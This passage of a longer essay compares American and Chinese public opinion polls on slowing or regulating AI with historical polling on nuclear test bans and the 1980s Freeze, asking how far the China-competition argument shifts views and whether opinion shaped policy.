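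Mentioning China does not always change the answer. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage potential risks to the United States, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development. That was about the same share as in the Axios poll, even though Fox's question included the adversary argument. The comparison is rough because the two polls sampled different groups and worded both options differently.

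In April 2026 Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked voters more bluntly whether they would accept stricter AI rules even if this could mean losing America's lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most would. In the 1982 poll, by contrast, support for a freeze fell from a large majority to a minority when the question included a Soviet advantage. But Change Research asked about a possible loss, while CBS and The New York Times described an actual Soviet advantage. Voters may also see a lead in AI as mostly a business matter, whereas in 1982 the defence secretary was saying that a freeze would invite a nuclear attack.

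One poll, now at least two years old, did find a clear shift. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible or policies to limit it, then repeated the question after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The group reports that support for the fastest development rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still preferred limits. The sponsor wanted to demonstrate this effect and so probably described the threat in strong terms, but the argument still moved only about one person in seven.

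Campaigners for regulation have also written questions that help their side. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which wants tighter limits on AI, found that 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach. But according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, the question offered a choice between moving fast to build the most powerful systems and stopping the release of tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could exploit. This wording made the adversary a reason for caution, so hawks could choose that option too. Earlier polling by the same group, which TIME reported, found 82 per cent in favour of slowing AI down.

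RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes strong support for keeping a competitive edge over China, though it also notes that Americans made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded app after its release in January 2025. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm. In its survey of American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43 per cent thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important.

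In the same survey, Pew Research Center reports, 36 per cent thought that China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent that the United States was, while 18 per cent thought the two were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Measurements of the best models put the United States ahead. The mistake affects how people understand other polls, since somebody who thinks China is already winning will not see much of an American lead to lose. It also suggests a weakness in the case for pacing, because Amodei wants to use part of America's lead for safety and only about one American in eight believes that the lead exists.

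None of these polls included a question about a joint pause with China, which is what PauseAI and most other campaigners for a halt want. Judging by the nuclear polls, a joint pause might be considerably more popular than a halt by the United States alone.

### Opinion in China

Two recent surveys covered both countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They showed each person pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The plans varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They estimated how much each feature mattered from how often people chose plans that had it.

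Across the seven countries, people chose plans that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and plans that put innovation first about 44 per cent. Americans strongly preferred safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but so slightly that the difference could easily be due to chance. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, and preferred governments to companies as regulators.

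The results on international rules are less encouraging for supporters of a treaty. People in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries are reluctant to give up a competitive position. But they did not ask about an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which both publics might view differently from rules made by a large international body.

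Respondents in China cannot be sure who will read their answers, so some may give the ones they think the government would like. Even sincere answers come from people whose news about AI is subject to censorship. A commercial survey company is also likely to reach city dwellers more easily than poor villagers, even if its sample has the right mix of ages and education. The Chinese preferences for government control and national rules are the hardest to take at face value, because both match official policy. The design of the experiment helps a little, because respondents choose between two whole plans and don't have to reveal which feature decided their choice.

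*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey that asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from software that gives non-lethal advice to weapons that kill without human approval. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. The promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, would therefore probably be popular in both China and the United States.

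People who saw AI as risky were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and his colleagues expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, those respondents have reached the adversary argument on their own, reasoning that their own army should have a technology because it is dangerous. But the survey shows only that the two attitudes go together, not why.

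### The results by condition

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides stop | 64% would stop tests (Gallup, 1957); 73% for a test ban (Harris, 1963); 72% for a freeze (CBS/New York Times, 1982) | No direct question; Americans have no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents prefer national ones (December 2025) |
| One side stops, or the question leaves out the rival | 28% would stop tests (Gallup, 1958); 22% for an American freeze (Gallup, 1983) | 77% want companies to go slowly (Axios Harris, 2025); 71% say AI is moving too fast (Economist/YouGov, 2026) |
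| The rival gains an advantage | 30% for a freeze (CBS/New York Times, 1982) | About 80% choose care over speed to stay ahead (Fox News, 2025); a majority would risk the American lead for stricter rules (Change Research, 2026); 50% prefer limits and 33% speed after a warning about China (America's New Majority Project) |
| The rival may cheat | 47% for a test ban without conditions, and 26% more with conditions such as inspection (Harris, 1963) | No direct question; 4% have a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply (America's New Majority Project) |

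The adversary argument was very effective against nuclear restraint that looked one-sided. It has been much less effective so far against AI restraint, but the AI poll questions are mostly about caution or regulation. A pollster who asked Americans whether to stop training new models while China continued might well get an answer closer to the one Gallup got in 1958.

### Did public opinion change anything?

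Graham thinks public opinion influenced policy, and that larger majorities had more influence. He estimates that a popular president can ignore a majority of less than 60 per cent, but above that level public opinion starts to prevail even over powerful officials. Above 70 per cent it usually determines the policy, and above 80 per cent it overcomes all opposition. Kennedy's return to testing in 1961 fits the rule, and so does Reagan's refusal to join the Soviet testing moratorium in 1986, when only 56 per cent of Americans wanted to join.

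The rule also fits the approval of the 1963 treaty, though it is not the only explanation. Graham counts 23 senators who had regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, so about a dozen more could have defeated the treaty. Polls published after negotiations ended showed at least 60 per cent support, and Graham thinks potential opponents decided the fight was not worth it. Kennedy also won the military chiefs' support by promising more underground tests, which must have mattered too.

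Campaigners had made poor use of public opinion before that. Stevenson's 1956 proposal often sounded one-sided, and Eisenhower, who had access to confidential State Department polls, attacked it for that. Peace groups then spent years emphasising fallout, but between 1958 and 1963 only about 10 to 20 per cent of people gave it as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. In November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was enough fallout in the air to be dangerous. Graham argues that campaigners could have won more support by talking about a verified agreement with Moscow, which most people already wanted.

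Graham adds that Kennedy did not know how popular such an agreement was when he settled for a partial ban, and that some of his advisers believed he later regretted settling. But Gallup had found 64 per cent support for a mutual halt in 1957, and Harris published his survey before the Moscow talks opened, so the White House had less excuse for not knowing this than Graham allows. A private count of senators also put a complete ban about ten votes short, so a better-informed president might have tried harder for one and still lost.

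The Freeze is a more serious problem for the rule. About 72 per cent of Americans wanted a mutual freeze, which under the rule should have been enough to determine policy. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), reports that freeze measures won on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots in November 1982. Yet Reagan never negotiated a freeze, and Congress kept paying for new missiles.

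The polls suggest that public opinion made it difficult for politicians to oppose a freeze in principle but easy to postpone one. In May 1983, when Gallup found strong support for a freeze, 43 per cent of the public also approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms, and 34 per cent disapproved. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* describes a public that wanted both peace and strength, and Reagan promised both. He favoured a resolution that called for a freeze, but only after cuts. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that the argument was now more about whether to freeze or reduce first than about whether to freeze at all.

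AI campaigners could face the same difficulty. Eight in ten voters say they want careful development, but almost any politician can claim to favour that. Polls that offer a list of options are also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. When pollsters in the late 1950s and early 1960s asked people to name the country's most important problems without a list, no more than 5 per cent mentioned nuclear testing, but about a third said they were interested in it when it appeared on one. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people, and politicians are more likely to hear from these groups.

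All the AI polls described here with known dates also came before September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and President Trump attacked the idea. Graham found that Republicans and Democrats normally differed little on nuclear testing but split sharply during the 1956 campaign and for about six months afterwards. Now that Trump has taken a side, the large majorities for caution on AI in both parties may not last.
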